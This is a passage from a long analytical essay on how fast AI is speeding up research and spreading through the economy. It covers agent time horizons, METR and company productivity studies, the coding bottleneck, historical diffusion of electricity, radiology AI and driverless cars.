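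By October, each OpenAI researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher's use would have cost a customer $2,400 a day. But the researchers credited people with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of those working on pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text, said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

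OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. A team that does equally well with agents and 60% of its staff must get about 1.7 times as much from each person. By Greenblatt's formula, that makes research about 1.3 times as fast, and the compute answer implies about 1.2 times. People may misjudge such hypotheticals, but these answers imply far smaller gains than the 12-fold estimates at Anthropic.

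### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In his September essay *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

In November Naam compared benchmark forecasts with the companies' records. At an 80% success rate, he puts the time horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which released similar data for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Extrapolating METR's horizons from ECI scores gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, 41 times as long. Naam says the gap is even wider for the forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. He also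 finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

Part of the gap arises because METR timed newcomers. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates are for people who already know the work, this difference could reduce the gaps to factors of about 3 and 4. The real gaps are probably larger, because ten is the top of the range.

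METR picks its own tasks, while OpenAI's researchers decide which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved. The researchers may have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would raise the success rate, or started delegating harder ones, which would lower it.

Faulty tasks can greatly shorten an agent's measured 80% horizon. If 15% of requests are too vague to complete or fail because a tool breaks, the agent has to complete 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. On a curve as flat as the one that fits OpenAI's October data, this shortens the measured horizon eightfold. If 20% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such problems and found that his conclusions changed little, but nobody knows exactly how many tasks are faulty.

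Other problems make the agents look better than they are. In OpenAI's September data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that seemingly finished work can also contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. So Naam is probably right that benchmarks greatly overstate how long agents can work reliably on real research, even if the gap isn't 33-fold.

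His claim that real-world progress is slow depends more on the choice of 80%. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to OpenAI's published success rates gives these rough values:

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the recent pace on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Each curve rests on only two success rates, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data, so they could easily be wrong. (The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he adjusted the data first.)

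The growth at lower success rates doesn't depend on the curve. In October agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. At that level of success, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months, unless the difference came from a change in which tasks researchers delegated.

### Faster research with unreliable agents

Agents can speed up research even if they fail about half the time, as long as people can spot the failures quickly. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the researcher does the task herself whenever the agent fails, she spends just under two hours on average, so she works about 1.5 times as fast. If each failure also confuses her for an hour, the average rises to about two and a half hours, and she works only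 about 1.2 times as fast.

A company's models could therefore improve twice as fast while its agents had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. METR's evidence mainly concerns the current speed of research, while people still catch the mistakes, and Naam's is more relevant to how soon AI could do the research without people. Agents that often fail at half-hour tasks are far from being able to run a project that lasts months, unless they can detect and repair their own errors.

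### Data that would decide between them

A company could draw a random sample of real research tasks and, before any agent starts, ask the people who would normally do them to estimate how long each would take. It could then run each new model on the same tasks. This would show whether agents were improving or researchers were just delegating different work. If success on these tasks rose about as fast as the benchmarks implied, METR's doubling would probably extend beyond well-specified work. The company would also have to record how long people spent helping the agents and correcting their results.

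Anthropic could test Imas and Garicano's explanation by publishing its monthly spending on staff, experiments and agents alongside its index scores. If the index rose faster only when spending did, AI would probably deserve less credit than METR gives it. If Naam's explanation is right, Anthropic's progress will slow once it has no leading company to catch up with.

METR may be able to publish some of this evidence itself. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems in October, similar to the access its own risk-assessment teams have. They can publish their assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models work.

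## Experiments and field studies of AI assistance

A model can do well on tests and still save people little time, because they have to explain the task to it, check the answer and fit the result into the rest of their work. Uplift is how much faster or more valuable work becomes when people use AI. The cleanest way to measure it is to randomly choose who may use AI and compare the results.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

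*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025. They worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve, and had contributed to them for five years on average. The projects had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

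The programmers listed real tasks they planned to do, such as fixing a particular bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Since they had defined the tasks before the flip, they couldn't appear faster by splitting a task in two or writing longer code. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

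The programmers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had shortened them by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

This result applies to early-2025 tools used by people who already knew their code very well, only 44% of whom had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. Other trials have found gains. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes three randomised trials inside companies, with 4,867 programmers in total. Those who got a tool that suggests code as they type completed about 26% more tasks, and the less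 experienced gained more. A count of completed tasks is easier to inflate than METR's measure, but newcomers also plausibly have more to gain from suggestions than someone with five years on a project.

### Why METR could not repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown for the returning programmers and from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown for the new ones.

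METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Programmers who use agents also often work on something else while they wait, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

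Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the gain from AI. Suppose a programmer has 100 hours of work and holds back from the trial 20 hours that AI could do in two. If AI saves 4% on the rest, the full workload takes about 79 hours with AI, a saving of 21%, but the trial measures only 4%. A reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives some support to this explanation. It found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The programmers could therefore predict to some extent where AI would help, so the tasks they held back probably had larger gains.

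In November 2026 METR tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used a single task with a clear score, and it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. But if changing models can matter this much, estimates of how much AI helps may go out of date within months.

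### A company that set out to double its output

Researchers can use company records to track people for years, although nobody assigns AI tools at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer.

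The records cover 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active programmer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers who made none, increased by a factor of 2.31.

AI may not have caused all of this, since much else changed at the company over the same months. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each programmer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. This later gain is less certain, because people who produce a lot also use AI a lot. Two stricter methods, which compare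 users only with people who hadn't yet started, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods probably understate a gain that grows over time.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the programmers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Using AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. METR found its slowdown in large, mature projects, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

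Reviewing all this code became a problem. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Programmers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, though faults in software design can take years to cause trouble. He and his colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound for the industry, because this company bought AI tools without limit and pushed hard for their use.

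### From code to software that people use

A merged pull request is not yet a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows how much output rose for programmers who had adopted every kind of tool, from automatic completion to agents that work alone.

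| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of software | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The doubling that He and colleagues found was in pull requests, so finished software could have increased much less.

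Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, especially in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps don't attract even a modest audience. The data don't show whether these apps are bad or people need more time to discover them. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where better code could save money without any downloads.

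Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same pattern in records from 718 companies. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, programmers wrote 30% more code and opened 23% more pull requests with AI, but the rise in completed software was not statistically significant. The average time to review and merge a change rose from 7 days to 10.5.

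### The bottleneck calculation

A simple calculation shows how a large gain in coding can turn into a much smaller one for the whole job. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of them spent on coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster. The project now takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, so the whole job is about 1.8 times faster. In general:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of time that coding used to take, and s is how many times faster coding has become. Even if coding took no time, this job would only be twice as fast. If AI also halved the other 50 hours, the job would take 30 hours and be 3.3 times faster.

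The calculation assumes that each project still needs the same amount of coding and other work. If AI's code takes longer to review, so that the other work grows from 50 hours to 60, the gain falls from 1.8-fold to 1.5-fold. The calculation also assumes that people can switch freely between the two kinds of work. If a team has five coders and five fully occupied reviewers, faster coding won't help it finish more projects until a coder moves to reviewing. To get the whole 1.8-fold gain, the company would have to move about four of the five coders.

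Reorganising the work can raise the gain further if code can replace some of the other work. For example, a team might build three versions of a feature and test them instead of holding meetings to choose one. Kwa's formula for this gain uses σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. The table applies the formula to the same job, with coding ten times faster, on the assumption that people divide their time as well as possible.

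| σ | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Gain for the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 0.25 | 15% | 2.0 times |
| 0.5 | 24% | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 91% | 5.5 times |

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which would keep the gain close to the simple calculation. But fixed proportions can't be right everywhere. If they were, code output in this example could at most double, however fast coding became, whereas output per contributor at Anthropic rose eightfold. Either Anthropic's staff have found ways to use code in place of other work, or much of the extra code is worth little.

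### Novices in a biology laboratory

Much of the work transhumanists care about, especially in medicine, involves handling physical things. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 76 of them had ordinary internet access and 77 could also use leading AI models. Both groups had to work out, without human guidance, how to grow cells, copy pieces of DNA and produce a virus.

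Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but this ratio is very uncertain because so few people succeeded, and its confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range for that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a moderate handicap and a very useful improvement.

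AI did seem to help with growing cells. 69% of people succeeded with it and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. In the DNA work, people using AI placed their first orders earlier but were no more likely to order the right things, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not make most novices competent at this work in eight weeks. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from advice.

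### What people say about their own productivity

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

These answers can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured by time saved, the academic's week is 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 times as productive. But without AI, the academic would not have thought the website worth building, so the true gain is much smaller. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call such projects "Cadillac tasks" in *Formal Uplift*.

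Even the answers about value are probably too high. In METR's first trial, programmers thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they had actually worked 0.84 times as fast. If people in 2026 overestimated by the same factor, a reported doubling would be a real gain of about a third. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, and the survey asked different people a different question. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

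The sample may lean towards people with strong views on AI, since only about 2% of those METR emailed replied.

### Later models and redesigned companies

A short trial can miss gains that take time to appear. At the company He and colleagues studied, a trial covering only the first use of AI would have found a gain of about 12%, while people who had used it for nine months were producing about twice as much as before. Practice may explain the growth, but Anthropic also released several better models during those months. He and colleagues tried to separate the two causes but couldn't, because when they tested a made-up release date in a month with no new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real dates.

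METR's first two trials also kept the organisation fixed, with programmers working under the same project rules whether or not they could use AI for a task. This made the comparison fair, but the trials couldn't measure what would happen if a company changed its rules for review, moved coders into testing or rewrote an old program so that AI could work on it more easily. To measure those effects, researchers would have to compare whole teams or companies for a year or more, during which the models would change several times.

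Better models alone may also add less than their test scores suggest. In the bottleneck calculation, where coding is half the job, a model that makes coding a hundred times faster instead of ten makes the whole job only 2.0 times faster instead of 1.8. To gain more than that, a company has to speed up the other half.

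## How long new technologies take to spread

American factory owners saved little by switching to electric motors until they redesigned their whole factories around them, and most took decades to do that. Economists often use this history to predict how quickly AI will change the economy.

### Electric motors in factories

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long iron shafts under the ceilings. Belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners put machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors. A repair in one department could stop the whole building.

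Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990).

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that the delay was mostly sensible. Power from utilities became cheap only after about 1914, when large regional stations replaced small local ones. Owners would also have lost money by scrapping steam-age factories that still worked. Many added a few electric motors, each turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. This "group drive" saved some energy but kept the old factory layout.

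The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also change one department without stopping the others. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output relative to labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, as we would expect if the cause was a technology they all used.

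Electricity was only part of the cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real hourly wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers had a strong reason to use labour more efficiently, and they were already investing heavily in new plants. If cheap immigrant labour had still been available, they might have waited longer.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the result a J-curve, in which measured productivity dips before it rises. Companies adopting a new technology spend staff time on training, new procedures and better data. Accountants count the wages as a cost straight away, but mostly don't count the new procedures as output.

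Suppose a company's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work. Output falls to 90, so productivity seems to drop by 10%, even though the company has built something useful. If all 100 then make 120 units the next year, productivity seems to rise by a third. That figure overstates the gain because it leaves out the earlier investment. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting such investment in computers and software would have raised the level of US productivity in 2017 by about 16%.

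The J-curve makes disappointing figures for AI hard to interpret, because they could appear either when companies are preparing for large gains or when AI isn't very useful. The first explanation is more convincing where early adopters have already started to do better than other companies. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found signs of this among American manufacturers. Productivity fell after companies adopted AI, but early adopters later grew faster.

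### Adoption lags

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) measured how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated when each country adopted a technology from the shape of its usage curve. Usage grows fastest soon after adoption and then flattens, so a curve that is still steep suggests a late start. For steam and motor ships, their 2008 draft dates adoption to 1813 in the United States, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Inventors had patented the first American steamboat in 1788, so even the US lag was 25 years.

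The average lag before a country adopted a technology was 45 years in the published paper and 47 in the draft, where the median was 35. These averages include poor countries and very old technologies, so they probably overstate the lag for AI in rich countries. But widespread use can come long after adoption.

Newer technologies have spread faster. In the draft, the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country fell by 4.3 years for each decade later the technology was invented. The trend was about as steep before 1950 as after it, so it began long before the internet. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of its results.

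| Technology | Year of invention used | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The lags depend heavily on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date electric vehicles from a General Motors prototype, but 4G from its commercial launch. They also measure 4G by how many people live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. AI isn't in their data, but its lag would be a few years if counted from ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and more than sixty if counted from the first neural networks.

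### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread the way earlier technologies did. They compare its importance to electricity's and expect its economic effects to take decades.

Their first premise is that AI has to pass through separate stages before it changes society, and their second is that something limits the speed of each. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of each stage:

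| Stage | Example | Main limits on speed |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
| Products | A code editor with AI | Making a capable model reliable and easy to use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning new skills and changing habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changing organisations, laws and shared rules |

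Critics object that the stages overlap much more for AI than they did for electricity. Nobody has to rewire a building to use a chatbot, and a developer can send a new model to hundreds of millions of phones and laptops in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". They argue that instant access removes one delay but probably makes the whole process only slightly faster, and that it feels much faster because people have to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it. The short lags for the internet and 4G support the critics on access, but are little guide to how long companies take to reorganise.

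A stronger objection to the second premise is that AI could help companies adopt it. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that could join a company like a new employee. The company wouldn't need to redesign its work around them, and they could connect old databases, write manuals and train staff. He thought companies might therefore skip much of the slow work of fitting weaker models into their business, and AI's economic value could jump.

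Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many obstacles lie outside the technology. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, despite its obvious drawbacks, because modernising it requires many institutions to act together. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that earlier technology has often already sped up the parts of a job that AI can do, while regulation or other outside constraints hold back the rest. In law, productivity gains may just help both sides produce more documents. These are good reasons to expect delays in courts and airports, but they apply much less to a software company, which can change its procedures without permission. New companies can also use AI from the start, as new factories in the 1920s did with unit drive.

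The third premise is that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes can have serious consequences. Ethan Zuckerman, discussing the essay in Prospect, mentions failed tools for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found that one widely used tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

People who believe in rapid adoption cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of this use is routine, such as transcribing dictated notes. The share of doctors who used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are fair evidence about those two years, but the models have improved a great deal since.

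Narayanan and Kapoor's last premise, that economic effects take decades, would matter less if AI could have large effects before most of society adopted it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, one company's self-improving systems become powerful while most workplaces are unchanged. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, sees this self-improvement as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't overcome outside limits on building and using powerful AI. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself.

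I think this is the strongest objection, because AI companies have less to reorganise and strong reasons to move quickly. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, which suggests that AI can change one industry's research within a couple of years. But faster research inside a laboratory wouldn't make hospitals adopt the results any sooner. It could give a few companies great power, or create serious risks, well before it transformed the economy.

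Other critics object to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts several of the essay's points about slow adoption but argues that the essay uses them to play down AI's impact. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that the word doesn't fit systems that could replace people in much of their work within decades. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it wouldn't have distinguished their view from the belief in coming superintelligence.

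In their 2025 restatement, they also expect slow effects even if AI improves rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. This makes the thesis hard to test. They expect the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, but decline to describe 2035 or 2045.

They did predict more specifically that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. But giving to charity isn't necessarily against a donor's interests, so this is only a partial test.

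### Access, use and reorganisation

Much of the disagreement about how fast AI is spreading comes from mixing up access, occasional use, intensive use and reorganised production.

Access to AI has spread fast. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, much faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison because social networks are of little use until other people join, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and required a subscription. They also point out that ChatGPT had apparently only doubled its users a year later. But growth then picked up again, and weekly users rose from 200 million in August 2024 to 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026.

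Most ChatGPT users use it lightly. In mid-2025 its 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each, and more than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. Narayanan and Kapoor report that less than 1% of users tried ChatGPT's reasoning models on a given day, almost a year after their release. The models had been hard to find and choose. GPT-5 removed much of that obstacle by choosing the model automatically, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said the share among free users rose to 7% within days.

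*AI as Normal Technology* cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. The Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) reports that the share of firms telling the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half of firms would use AI by about 2031. The Census Bureau's survey counts a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

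Large companies are further ahead. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The lack of change could be the dip in the J-curve, but it also fits the field studies in which programmers wrote much more code without finishing much more software.

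Revenue is better evidence of intensive use than the number of users. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026, and a later Axios report, based on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a Reuters source. Even with the lower figure for OpenAI, the two companies' combined annualised revenue is more than $100 billion.

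That is still only about 0.1% of the world's output. If it tripled every year, it would pass 2% in three years, which is far faster than electricity spread. But some of the money comes from AI start-ups spending their investors' funds, so ordinary businesses may rely on AI less than the revenue suggests.

### Radiology since 2016

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose students had built the network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

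By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. American hospitals still offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). The Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

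Some of the delay was technical. Most products look for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. Early systems also did worse at hospitals outside their training data. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to detect pneumonia had learned to tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, identifying the hospital raised the network's score in training but didn't help elsewhere.

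Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. One study found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it, and the rest on things like talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI did all the reading and radiologists spent no time on it, each could handle about 1.6 times as many cases. Hospitals would still need more radiologists if demand for scans grew by more than that.

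Legal limits matter more where the software already works well. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each breast scan. In a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, AI picked out the scans that needed only one reader. Reading work fell by 44%, and the doctors found 29% more cancers. American hospitals usually have only one reader per scan, so they can eliminate that reader's work only by letting the software work alone. Regulators have cleared most products only to assist a doctor, and some malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed.

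Payment can matter even more than accuracy, since hospitals can adopt software within a few years if someone pays for it, whether or not it helps patients. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for computer-aided detection in mammograms in 2002. By 2008 hospitals used it for about three-quarters of the screening mammograms Medicare covered. In 2015 a large study found that it hadn't made diagnosis more accurate.

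### Driverless cars

In 2004 the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert. The best one travelled just over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Google started developing self-driving cars in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021.

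Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Arizona had explicitly allowed cars with nobody inside since March 2018, so the law didn't cause the final delay there. The cars had to handle rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and engineers couldn't list all of these in advance or collect examples quickly.

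Proving that a self-driving car is safe also takes a long time. American drivers kill about one person for every 100 million miles. In 2016 researchers at RAND, a policy institute, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo made this comparison itself, and its cars mostly drove in places it had chosen, but these facts are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

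Technical, legal and commercial problems can also cause one another. In October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and said expanding it would take too much time and money. Ford and Volkswagen had already closed their joint driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022, mainly because they thought profits were too far away.

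Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 400,000 in February 2026, across six American metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. The remaining delays are increasingly legal and commercial. Waymo has to buy and equip cars, build depots, map each city and get permission to operate. In February 2026 New York's governor dropped a plan to allow driverless taxis outside New York City.

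If an average Waymo ride is five miles long, 400,000 rides a week amount to about 0.003% of all the miles Americans drive. Even if that share doubled every year, it wouldn't reach a tenth of American driving until late 2037. Driverless cars took 16 years to get from the desert race to a public taxi service in Phoenix, and on this estimate they would take another 17 to become a common way to travel.

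## Medicine, nanotechnology and brain interfaces

Driverless taxis spread slowly even after engineers had made them work, and most of the technologies Kurzweil expects in the 2030s don't work yet. He predicts treatments that outpace ageing, robots in the bloodstream that fight disease, and wireless links between the brain and the cloud. All of these need experiments on materials or living bodies, which take time however clever the people or machines planning them are.

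### Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds years to people's remaining life expectancy at least as fast as those years pass. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey argued in *Escape Velocity* (2004) that even a modest success against ageing could lead to much larger ones. Researchers wouldn't have to defeat ageing all at once, because each advance could keep people alive until the next.

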